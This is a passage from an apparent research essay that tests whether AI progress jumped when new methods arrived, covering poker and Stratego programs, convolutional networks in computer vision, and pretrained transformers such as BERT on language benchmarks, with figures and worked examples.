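A later variant, CFR+, solved the full limit game. It resets any negative regret total to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time comes back into use as soon as it starts to do well. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand to a perfect opponent. The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because someone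 who played perfectly against Cepheus for twelve hours a day over seventy years could still not be confident of coming out ahead.

| Year | Game | Method | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, an artificial game | Linear programming | 3.9 million |
| 2007 | Simplified limit hold'em | CFR | 57 million |
| 2012 | Simplified limit hold'em | CFR | 38 billion |
| 2014 | Full limit hold'em, without duplicate card suits | CFR+ | 13.8 trillion |

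These figures imply just under fourfold growth a year, both from 2005 to 2007 and from 2007 to 2012. The 2014 solution came about two and a half years ahead of that trend. Four points from different games make a rough trend, but they look more like steady scaling than a break in 2007.

Playing strength probably did jump in 2007, after three years with little progress. The University of Alberta's 2003 program, PsOpti4, was still the core of its competition entry in 2006. PsOpti4 loses about 75 mbb per hand (±24) to Cepheus, while Alberta's 2007 entry, built with CFR, loses 27. The difference is close to the 50 mbb that a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. After that the loss fell gradually, to 8 mbb by 2011. But CFR may account for only about half of the 2007 jump. In matches precise to about 20 mbb, a program that used another new iterative method beat PsOpti4 by 28 mbb, and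 the best CFR program beat it by 55.

Much of the progress after 2007 came from greater computing power. Between 2007 and 2014, the number of decision points in the largest solved game grew about 240,000-fold, while the processor time used grew about 6,000-fold, from roughly 1,300 hours to 900 years. Since the computation CFR needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of decision points, CFR+, better engineering and faster processors together account for the remaining factor of about 40.

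The effect of extra effort is harder to isolate. The Annual Computer Poker Competition started in 2006, a year before CFR, and attracted dozens of research groups and hobbyists. Bowling and colleagues credit it with much of the progress. Researchers probably developed the new methods sooner because of the competition, but more contestants could not have removed the memory limit on linear programming.

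Poker in 2007 is also an imperfect example of a catch-up jump, because no finished method had been available to try earlier. Regret matching was seven years old, but the step that made it usable in large games was new, and its inventors tested it on poker first.

### Search returns in no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody could solve it in full. Programs instead solved a simplified model with about 10^14 situations and rounded the opponent's bets to the nearest size in the model. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) reports that four of these programs could each lose more than three big blinds per hand to an opponent looking for their weaknesses, four times what a player loses by always folding.

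The poker program DeepStack works out a new strategy each time it has to act. It tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. It then uses CFR to solve the next part of the game, under conditions that stop the opponent from gaining by having played differently earlier. A neural network estimates the values beyond that part. The researchers trained the network on 11 million random poker situations that they had already solved.

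Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, which first computes a "blueprint" for a simplified version of the whole game, then solves the later betting rounds in more detail as they arise. Pluribus extended search to six-player poker, where CFR no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

| Program | Year | Opponents | Hands | Result (mbb per hand) | Statistical strength |
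|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2015 | Team of professionals | 80,000 | −91 | Inconclusive |
| DeepStack | 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 | Over 4 standard errors from zero |
| Libratus | 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | Professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | +48 | Standard error 25 |

The win rates are not comparable, because the opponents differed. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, and only 11 of the 33 completed their 3,000 hands. After a correction that removes much of the luck, DeepStack's margin is 486 mbb, more than 20 standard errors from zero. The Pluribus figure already includes a similar correction and is still less than two standard errors from zero.

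Search seems to explain most of Libratus's advantage over earlier programs. Without search, its blueprint was about equal to the best program of 2016, losing by 8 ± 15 mbb (95% margin of error). With search, Libratus won by 63 ± 28. Adding search was a second change of method, ten years after CFR. Computing power can't be the whole explanation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where both programs originated, Libratus needed about 15 million core hours to develop its strategy and Pluribus only 12,400.

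### What people still designed

These programs still relied on abstraction, treating similar situations as identical. In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups per betting round, using a measure of winning chances they chose themselves. By 2017 algorithms did most of the sorting. Libratus's blueprint reduced 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round to 1.25 million groups, but its search treated every hand separately. DeepStack grouped hands into 1,000 clusters before passing them to its network.

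Bet sizes depended more on human judgement. Libratus took most of its bet sizes from those common in earlier competition programs, and DeepStack considered only two or three sizes plus going all-in. Only the solution to limit hold'em used no such simplifications.

### Stratego and the limits of the poker methods

DeepStack-style search needs a value for every hand a player might hold, and hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind's attempt at the game, published in 2022, took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars of computing but did not surpass the best humans.

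*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the history of Stratego, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos uses policy-gradient learning, in which a neural network plays against itself and raises the probability of moves that lead to wins. In games with hidden information, this tends to cycle between strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors. The researchers therefore penalised the network for straying too far from random play, and reduced both the penalty and the size of the learning steps as training went on. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos plays out candidate moves on likely boards, then makes one more learning step for the current position.

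Training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the DeepMind program's computing cost, and used 1/30 as many games, so a lack of money or computing power can't explain why the earlier attempt fell short. The same techniques also beat leading players at Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego, and set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

Results from 2026 suggest the approach works more widely. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a transformer trained for seven days on four graphics processors to play a strategy game with hidden territory. The transformer beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that continues learning for more than one step during play. In Battleship,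 the program won over 80% of games against an opponent that did no extra learning.

Stratego fits the pattern of a catch-up jump better than poker did in 2007, because policy-gradient learning and transformers had already succeeded elsewhere. But the rule that kept training stable dates only from 2023, so the complete method was still new. Stratego also lacks a long series of ratings for calculating how early the result came.

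## Convolutional networks replacing hand-designed vision features

Convolutional networks were already an old method when they took over computer vision. Researchers used them heavily in the 1990s and then turned to support vector machines, according to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013). In 2012 a large convolutional network won an image-labelling contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon tried networks on most other vision tasks, with mixed results. Networks leapt ahead in object detection, failed to beat the existing trend on the main test of face recognition, and at first lost to engineered methods in measuring motion.

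### The engineered pipeline

Before 2012, most systems for labelling images worked in three steps:

1. Features: the program described small patches of the image by the directions in which brightness changed. The standard descriptors, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), divide a patch into blocks and record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each block.
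2. Encoding: the program condensed thousands of descriptors into one list of fixed length. The simplest way was to sort them into a few thousand groups of similar patches, called visual words, and count how often each word appeared. Fisher vectors also record how the descriptors in a group differ from its average.
3. Classification: a support vector machine learned how to weigh the entries in this list. It looks for the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin.

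Only the classifier learned from labelled images. People had designed the descriptors and chosen the encoding.

Finding an object's position needed something more. A deformable part model has a HOG template for the whole object and smaller templates for parts, such as the wheels of a bicycle. It scores each position in the image by this rule:

score = match for the whole + sum over parts of (match for the part − penalty for displacement)

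The penalty lets a part move a little from its usual place, so the model can still recognise a bicycle seen from a slightly different angle.

### What a convolutional network learns instead

A convolutional network starts from raw pixels and learns its own descriptors together with the classifier. In each layer, it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the input. At every position it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results:

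*y*(*i*, *j*) = sum over *m* and *n* of *w*(*m*, *n*) × *x*(*i* + *m*, *j* + *n*)

Here *x* is the input, *w* is the filter and *y* is the output. Take a four-by-four image that is dark (0) on the left and bright (9) on the right, and a two-by-two filter:

| Image | Filter | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 9 9 | −1 1 | 0 18 0 |
| 0 0 9 9 | −1 1 | 0 18 0 |
| 0 0 9 9 | | 0 18 0 |
| 0 0 9 9 | | |

At the top left, the filter covers four zeros and gives 0. One step to the right, it covers a 0 and a 9 in each row, which gives −0 + 9 − 0 + 9 = 18. After another step, it covers four nines, which cancel out to give 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges where dark turns to bright.

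The network then sets negative outputs to zero. Some layers also apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. If the edge in the example moved one pixel to the left, every row of the output would become 18, 0, 0, but the maximum would still be 18. Pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts and discards exact positions.

Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels, and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The first layer usually ends up with filters for edges and colour contrasts, which resemble the hand-designed descriptors. In higher layers, Girshick and colleagues found units that responded to dog faces, text or red blobs. The engineered pipeline had nothing comparable between its edge descriptors and the final classifier.

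### AlexNet and the problem of three data points

AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, had 60 million adjustable weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The 2012 runner-up used Fisher vectors and had an error rate of 26.2%. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images, which affects each figure by less than half a percentage point.

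The estimate by AI Impacts that AlexNet came three to six years early rests on a single interval, from 2010 to 2011. The engineered entries of 2012 did no better than the winner of 2011, so one could also say that the old approach had gained 2.4 points in two years instead of one. Spreading the same gain over two years changes the answer considerably:

| Measure | Years early, using 2010–2011 | Years early, using 2010–2012 |
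|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 | 8 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4 | 10 |
| 1 / error rate | 6 | 13 |

Unlike AI Impacts' procedure, the second calculation counts results from the same year as AlexNet as part of the earlier trend. Still, it moves two of the three measures past the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

The contest's organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, removing some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach", and changed more in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the scale of the task stayed the same. But if the 2011 change in categories lowered the error rate by one percentage point, the real improvement that year was 1.4 points, and AlexNet's lead on raw error grows from three years to nearly six. The finding of no discontinuity above ten years is therefore weak evidence in either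 direction.

It is also unclear how long the field had been lagging. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. A similar network might have won earlier if someone had built it.

Progress in the ImageNet contest stayed faster after the switch to convolutional networks, as the simple model of a catch-up jump predicts. The winning error fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012 with AlexNet, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, when it reached 6.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015, below the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports for the better of two human annotators. But effort also grew. The contest attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

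### Reusing features from ImageNet

Most vision tasks had far fewer labelled images than ImageNet, but a network trained on ImageNet could still be useful for them if its descriptors worked on other kinds of picture. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested this in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*. They fed images from other tasks into OverFeat, a network already trained on ImageNet, without retraining it. They then used 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers as input to a support vector machine.

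For the last two tasks in the table, the program had to find other pictures of the same building or sculpture, and it did so by comparing the numbers directly. The extra processing mainly involved adding cropped and rotated copies of the images or, for buildings and sculptures, searching over parts of each picture.

| Task | Best engineered system (%) | Network features (%) | With extra processing (%) |
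|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Oxford buildings | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
| Sculptures | 45.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 |

Without extra processing, the network's features performed worse than the competing systems on five of the seven tasks. With it, they performed better on all five labelling tasks but still worse on buildings and sculptures. Razavian and colleagues left out engineered systems that check whether the geometry of two pictures matches, so the comparison on buildings may overstate the network's relative performance.

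Few of these wins were clearly jumps. In the scores that Razavian and colleagues list for indoor scenes, engineered systems had improved from 26.1% in 2009 to 64.0% in 2013, more than nine points a year. The network's extra five points in 2014 were about half a year of progress at that rate. On PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition contest with 20 kinds of object, the best listed score had risen only from 70.5% in 2011 to 71.1% in 2013. At that rate, a gain of six points equals twenty years of progress, but the estimate is unreliable because it rests on such a small difference between two systems.

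The saving in effort was more consistent. The best hand-engineered system for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its part detectors, but someone with a downloaded network could now beat it using a standard classifier.

### Object detection with R-CNN

At the 2012 ImageNet workshop, researchers argued over whether AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection, which requires a program to draw a box around each object as well as name it. Girshick and colleagues describe scores on PASCAL VOC, then the standard detection test, as nearly flat from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing systems in ever larger ensembles.

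The usual score is mean average precision. A detector ranks its boxes by confidence, and its average precision is high if it finds most of the objects and puts few wrong boxes near the top. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. The final score is the mean of the average precision for each kind of object.

Girshick and colleagues' R-CNN combines an engineered search with a convolutional network. The search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. The program stretches each region to a fixed size, the network turns it into 4,096 numbers, and a support vector machine for each kind of object scores the result. A last step adjusts each region's edges.

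R-CNN scored 53.7% on the VOC 2010 test, compared with 40.4% for the top system on the leaderboard and 33.4% for the widely used deformable part model. The fairest comparison is with an engineered system that examined regions from the same search but described them with SIFT features and visual words. That system scored 35.1%, while R-CNN scored 50.2% without adjusting its bounding boxes, so replacing the features and classifier raised the score by about 15 points.

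R-CNN beat the best previous system by 13.3 points. Whether that was a ten-year discontinuity depends on how slowly scores had been rising before it. If the previous system was at most a year old, the lead amounts to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate only if that rate was below about 1.2 points a year. "Small gains" could mean slightly more or slightly less than that.

On VOC 2007, much of the improvement came from reusing ImageNet training. A deformable part model scored 33.7%. R-CNN scored 46.2% with a network trained only to label ImageNet pictures, and 54.2% after fine-tuning, or further training on the smaller VOC collection. Adjusting the boxes raised the score to 58.5%, and a deeper network, VGG16, later raised it to 66.0%. Fine-tuning became common where labels are scarce, including in medical imaging.

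Using a convolutional network didn't guarantee better results than hand-designed features. Another group had a network predict the positions of objects directly and scored 30.5% on VOC 2007, below the deformable part model. Most teams in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest used convolutional networks, but the winner, with 22.6%, relied mainly on engineered colour descriptors and used a network only to rescore its results. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same test. It came about a year after AlexNet, and researchers apparently spent much of that year finding a design that worked.

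### Labelling every pixel

Segmentation assigns each pixel to a kind of object or to the background. The standard score, mean intersection over union, is the average over all classes of a simple ratio: the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a program marks 80 pixels as cat, 100 pixels really are cat, and 60 are in both groups, the two groups cover 120 pixels in total, so the score for cats is 60/120, or 50%.

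On this task, R-CNN's features only roughly matched the best hand-engineered system, from 2012, scoring 47.9% on VOC 2011 against 47.6%. Girshick and three other researchers then built on R-CNN and reached 52.6%. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) raised the score to 62.7% and cut the time per image from about 50 seconds to less than a fifth of a second. An expanded paper of the same title by Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) reported 67.2% on the VOC 2012 test, up from 62.2% for the 2014 version.

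The last layers of an image-labelling network normally combine the whole picture into a single answer. Long and colleagues converted these layers into convolutions, so that the network gives an answer for each part of the picture. The network then enlarges this coarse map of answers to full size and sharpens it with information from earlier layers.

The 2014 result is often described as a 20% relative improvement, measured against a previous best that already used a network. Compared with the engineered system of 2012, the gain was 15 points over two years, with R-CNN's tie as an intermediate step. The 2014 system and the previous best therefore both belong partly to the same transition.

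The timing also depended on better ImageNet networks. In early tests on validation images, Long and colleagues scored 56.0% with VGG16, from 2014, but only 39.8% with AlexNet. The best engineered system had scored 46.4% on similar images. More training images and sharper maps later added nearly seven points to the VGG16 version. If AlexNet had gained as much, it would only have matched the engineered system. Segmentation was therefore probably not far behind what existing networks could do in 2012, and the delay before networks took over was short.

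### Face recognition

DeepFace, a Facebook system, judges whether two photographs show the same person. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) report 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs. The previous best was 96.33%, and people score 97.53% on closely cropped faces.

Accuracy was already rising before DeepFace. The best earlier scores listed in the DeepFace paper rose from 93.30% in 2012 to 96.33% in 2013, so DeepFace's gain of one point was smaller than the previous year's gain of three. It was also smaller when measured by the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error, so the smaller gain isn't just due to accuracy flattening near 100%. On faces in YouTube videos, though, DeepFace scored 91.4%, while four other systems, all from 2013, had scored between 78.9% and 79.7%. Those four systems are too close together in time to establish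 an earlier trend.

DeepFace's advance came only partly from its network. The system first fits each face to a hand-built three-dimensional model and turns it to face the camera. A single network reached 97.0% accuracy with this step, 94.3% with simpler two-dimensional alignment and 87.9% with no alignment. Engineered features and a support vector machine, applied to the same turned faces, reached 91.4%.

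Facebook's researchers also trained DeepFace on much more data: 4.4 million labelled photographs of 4,030 people, compared with about 100,000 photographs for the best earlier system. When they used only a tenth of the photographs, the network's error rate at identifying people in that collection rose from 8.7% to 20.7%. Facebook's photographs gave its researchers an advantage that other groups would have struggled to match with any method.

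### Where the first networks lost

Optical flow is the apparent motion of every pixel from one video frame to the next. Engineered methods typically search for motion in which pixels keep their brightness and neighbouring pixels move in similar ways. FlowNet, a convolutional network published in 2015, instead learned to predict the motion directly from two frames.

FlowNet was fast but inaccurate. *FlowNet 2.0* (Ilg, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) compares it and an improved version with engineered methods on three benchmarks. Sintel comes from an animated film, KITTI comes from driving scenes, and Middlebury has many small motions. Errors on Sintel and Middlebury are the average distance in pixels between predicted and true positions, while errors on KITTI are the share of pixels with a large error.

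| Method | Sintel, harder version | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpicFlow (engineered) | 6.29 | 27.1% | 0.39 | 42.6 |
| FlowFields (engineered) | 5.81 | – | 0.33 | 22.8 |
| FlowNet, simple version | 7.52 | – | – | 0.018 |
| FlowNet 2.0 | 5.74 | 11.5% | 0.52 | 0.123 |

The Sintel and KITTI figures for FlowNet 2.0 come from versions fine-tuned on each benchmark. By late 2016 the network was level with the engineered methods on Sintel, far ahead on KITTI and still behind on Middlebury. The original FlowNet was already more than a thousand times faster than these methods in 2015, but it was less accurate on Sintel, where the networks caught up slowly.

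Stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras, followed a related path. In 2015, Jure Žbontar and Yann LeCun trained a network to judge whether small patches from the two images matched, then used engineered steps to assemble the depth map. A network that predicted the whole map appeared soon afterwards and was much faster but less accurate. Networks of that kind took the lead on the KITTI benchmark in 2017.

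### Labels and transferable features

The source of the training signal explains much of the difference between these tasks. Detection and segmentation could reuse features learned on ImageNet. Long and colleagues got their first strong results from only 1,112 segmented images, and say that training the same network from scratch wasn't feasible. DeepFace had its own dataset of millions of labeled faces.

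Optical flow had neither advantage. People can't easily mark the true motion of every pixel in a video, so FlowNet learned from about 22,000 artificial image pairs showing chairs moving across random backgrounds. Features learned from image labelling were also less suitable. A network that labels pictures should give the same label when an object shifts slightly, but estimating optical flow means measuring those shifts. Girshick and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in R-CNN, whose most common mistake was putting a box slightly in the wrong place. They suspected that ImageNet training was partly responsible.

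Changes to the training data and schedule contributed about as much to FlowNet 2.0's improvement as changes to the network design. The better of the two original FlowNet designs had an average error of 4.31 pixels on the easier Sintel training scenes. Ilg and colleagues reduced this by about 30%, to 3.04, by training for longer and following the chairs with more realistic artificial scenes. Training on the realistic scenes first worked worse. They then chained three networks together, shifting the second frame by the motion estimated so far before running each further network, which reduced the remaining error by about 30%, to 2.10. The idea of shifting the image came from engineered methods.

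The large lead on KITTI is also evidence that labels matter. KITTI provides real driving scenes with measured motion, and fine-tuning on them brought the error down to roughly half that of the best engineered methods on the 2012 version of the test. But labels don't explain everything, because a first attempt at any new approach had to compete with engineered flow methods that had been refined for years.

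The ImageNet labelling contest ended in 2017 with a winning error rate of 2.25%. Convolutional networks have since lost much of their lead to large pretrained transformers, which performed best on most of these tasks in 2025 and 2026. These newer models often include some convolutional layers, especially for optical flow and stereo matching. Many researchers train them on unlabelled images, as Meta did with DINOv3 in 2025, and then reuse the features for detection, segmentation and depth estimation with little or no retraining.

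## Pretrained transformers replacing task-specific language models

In 2017, researchers still designed a separate neural network for each language task, such as answering questions about a text or spotting paraphrases. By the end of 2018, a single pretrained transformer could beat most of these designs after brief extra training on each task. Within another year, scores on several benchmarks had passed estimates of human performance. It is less clear how far this exceeded the earlier trend, and how much of the gain came from better language understanding.

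### A separate design for each task

Most systems in 2017 started from word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from raw text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Each word had one vector, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Researchers designed the layers above the vectors for a single task and trained them only on that task's labelled examples.

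In natural language inference, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One leading system, ESIM, read both sentences with LSTMs, matched words across them, compared the matched parts and passed the results through another LSTM. Question-answering systems arranged their layers differently. Unlike the vision systems built on SIFT, these networks learned their own features, so they were hand-engineered only in that people designed how the parts fitted together.

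Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, took a first step away from this approach with ELMo. They trained LSTMs on about 30 million sentences to predict the next and previous words, then fed the networks' internal states into existing task-specific models as extra input. The combined systems set records on all six tasks the team tested.

The gains over earlier records were modest. On SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, ELMo raised one system's score from 81.1 to 85.8, but another system had already reached 84.4. The score, F1, measures how much the words in a system's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. If the correct answer is "in March 1918" and the system gives "March 1918", all of its words are right but it found only two of the three, so its F1 is 80 out of 100.

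### Self-attention

The transformer came from machine translation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it around self-attention, which updates the representation of each word using all the others. From each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It then calculates:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

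*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of each key. The product *QK*ᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Suppose the network is updating "it" in a sentence about a dog and a ball. In this invented example, *d* is 4, and the query for "it" scores 4 against the key for "dog", 2 against "ball" and 0 against "it". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new representation of "it" is the sum of the three words' values, each multiplied by its weight, so it comes mostly from "dog". A transformer does this several times in parallel with different learned parameters, and repeats it over many layers.

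In an LSTM, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence passes through 49 steps to reach the last word. Self-attention connects the two words in one step and processes all positions at once, which suits graphics processors. Vaswani and colleagues' largest model set translation records after training for three and a half days on eight of these processors.

### Learning from hidden words

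In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues combined the transformer with pretraining. They trained their model, GPT, to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned all its weights on the labelled examples for one task.

GPT could use only the words to the left of each position. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted a network that used the words on both sides, but such a network could copy the word it was supposed to predict, so they hid some of the words. BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the network has to recover the originals.

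Their example is "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the chosen word. In 80% of cases a blank marker replaces the word, in 10% a random word replaces it, as in "my dog is apple", and in 10% the sentence stays the same. The marker never appears in real tasks, so the other two cases make the network keep a useful representation of every word. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right word. If it gives "hairy" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 50% the loss is 0.7. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss over a corpus of 3.3 billion words.

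Fine-tuning adds very few weights to the network. For natural language inference, BERT reads the premise and hypothesis together and condenses them into 1,024 numbers, which a new output layer turns into scores for the three labels. That layer has 3,072 weights, compared with 340 million in the pretrained network. For SQuAD, the new layer scores each word as a possible start or end of the answer. Pretraining the large version took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips, but fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single cloud device.

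### The scores and the human baselines

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks into one benchmark, scored by a simple average. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) followed with eight harder tasks. A second version of SQuAD added questions that the passage doesn't answer.

| Date | System | GLUE | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
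| Early 2018 | ELMo | 66.5 | 85.8 | – | – |
| Mid-2018 | GPT | 72.8 | – | – | – |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 69.0 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 | – | 89.8 | – |
| October 2019 | T5 | – | – | – | 88.9 |
| | People | 87.1 | 91.2 | 89.5 | 89.8 |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more training. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, which writes every answer as text, so it doesn't even need a new output layer for each task.

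Pretrained transformers soon passed the human baselines. When *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) published the GLUE baseline in May 2019, the best system scored 83.9. By early July, another pretrained transformer, XLNet, had passed the baseline with 88.4. RoBERTa passed the SQuAD 2.0 baseline that month, nine months after BERT appeared. SuperGLUE's designers expected its gaps to be hard to close, but T5 came within a point of the human score in five months, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed it in January 2021.

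GLUE was only six months old when BERT appeared, too new to have a trend against which to measure a discontinuity. SQuAD 1.1 allows a rough estimate. The best ensemble, a group of networks that vote, scored 87.4 in November 2017. About a year later, BERT's strongest competitor had reached 91.7, already above the human baseline, and BERT's own ensemble scored 93.2. At the earlier rate of 4.3 points a year, BERT's extra 1.5 points put it about four months ahead of trend, or about eight months if progress is measured by the reciprocal of the error. BERT transformed how researchers worked, but it was barely a discontinuity on the best-known test.

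### Pretraining, architecture, data and computation

Radford and colleagues measured the effects of pretraining and architecture separately. GPT averaged 74.7 on eight GLUE tasks. It averaged 59.9 without pretraining and 69.1 with an LSTM in place of the transformer. Pretraining therefore added about 15 points, and the transformer added between five and six. The comparison may overstate the transformer's contribution, because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve.

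Devlin and colleagues report that an older design with ELMo averaged about 70 on the same tasks. A transformer without pretraining would therefore have scored ten points below existing systems, while a pretrained LSTM would have roughly matched them. However, the transformer's advantage may grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for predicting text.

Devlin and colleagues tested how much BERT benefits from seeing the text on both sides of a word. When they trained it left to right instead, its accuracy on MultiNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, fell from 83.9% to 82.1%. Its score on SQuAD 1.1 fell ten points, and adding an LSTM on top recovered seven of them. Size had a larger effect on inference. MultiNLI accuracy rose from 77.9% with a narrow three-layer network to 86.6% with a wider 24-layer one.

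In Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, the researchers kept BERT's architecture and changed almost everything about its training:

| Cumulative change | MultiNLI (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Large BERT | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| New training procedure, similar text | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| Ten times as much text | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Five times as many training steps | 90.2 | 89.4 |

Most of the gain came from the new procedure, but that procedure also used much more computation. BERT trained on 256 million sequences, most of them 128 tokens long. RoBERTa's first version trained on about 800 million, nearly all close to 512 tokens. That is roughly ten times as many tokens, counting repeats, so the gain in that row can't all be attributed to better settings. Adding new text without extra training steps made little difference.

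T5 had up to 11 billion weights, about 32 times as many as BERT, and trained on 750 gigabytes of filtered web text, compared with 16 gigabytes for BERT. These experiments suggest that pretraining mattered most for the first jump in performance, while size and computation accounted for much of the later progress.

### How good the benchmarks were

GLUE was likely to favour pretraining because its designers included tasks with few labelled examples to reward systems that carry over knowledge from elsewhere. On RTE, an inference task with 2,500 training examples, the best score rose from 61.7% before GPT to 88.2% with RoBERTa. On a sentiment task with 67,000 examples, it rose only from 93.2% to 96.7%.

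The human baseline was also a conservative estimate, as Nangia and Bowman acknowledge. Their paid workers saw brief instructions and 20 examples per task, while BERT was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples for some tasks. On the examples where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a gap of ten points instead of seven. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises similar doubts about SuperGLUE, where some human scores are based on only 100 test examples.

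A single task also determined when systems passed the human baseline on GLUE. WNLI tests whether a system can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, and until 2019 no system beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer. RoBERTa reached 89.0% with extra processing designed for this task. If RoBERTa had scored 65.1% on WNLI, its GLUE average would have been about 85.8, below the human baseline of 87.1.

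The inference datasets had a deeper flaw. Researchers paid people to write a hypothesis for each label, and the writers developed habits that revealed the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) calls these patterns annotation artifacts. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, one writer produced the entailment "There are at least three people on a loading dock". For the neutral label, the writer added a motive, that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family. A simple classifier that never saw the premise got about 67% right on SNLI, a large inference dataset, and 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) repeated the test on ten datasets, and on six of them a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing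 the most common label.

Artifacts inflate scores for old and new systems alike, so they can't by themselves explain why BERT did better than ESIM. But a stronger network may also be better at exploiting subtler shortcuts. The HANS test set, from 2019, targets three of them. In these invented examples, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise doesn't imply it:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis |
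|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The nurse was helped by the pilot. | The nurse helped the pilot. |
| Unbroken sequence of words | The nurse near the pilot slept. | The pilot slept. |
| Complete clause | If the pilot slept, the nurse left. | The pilot slept. |

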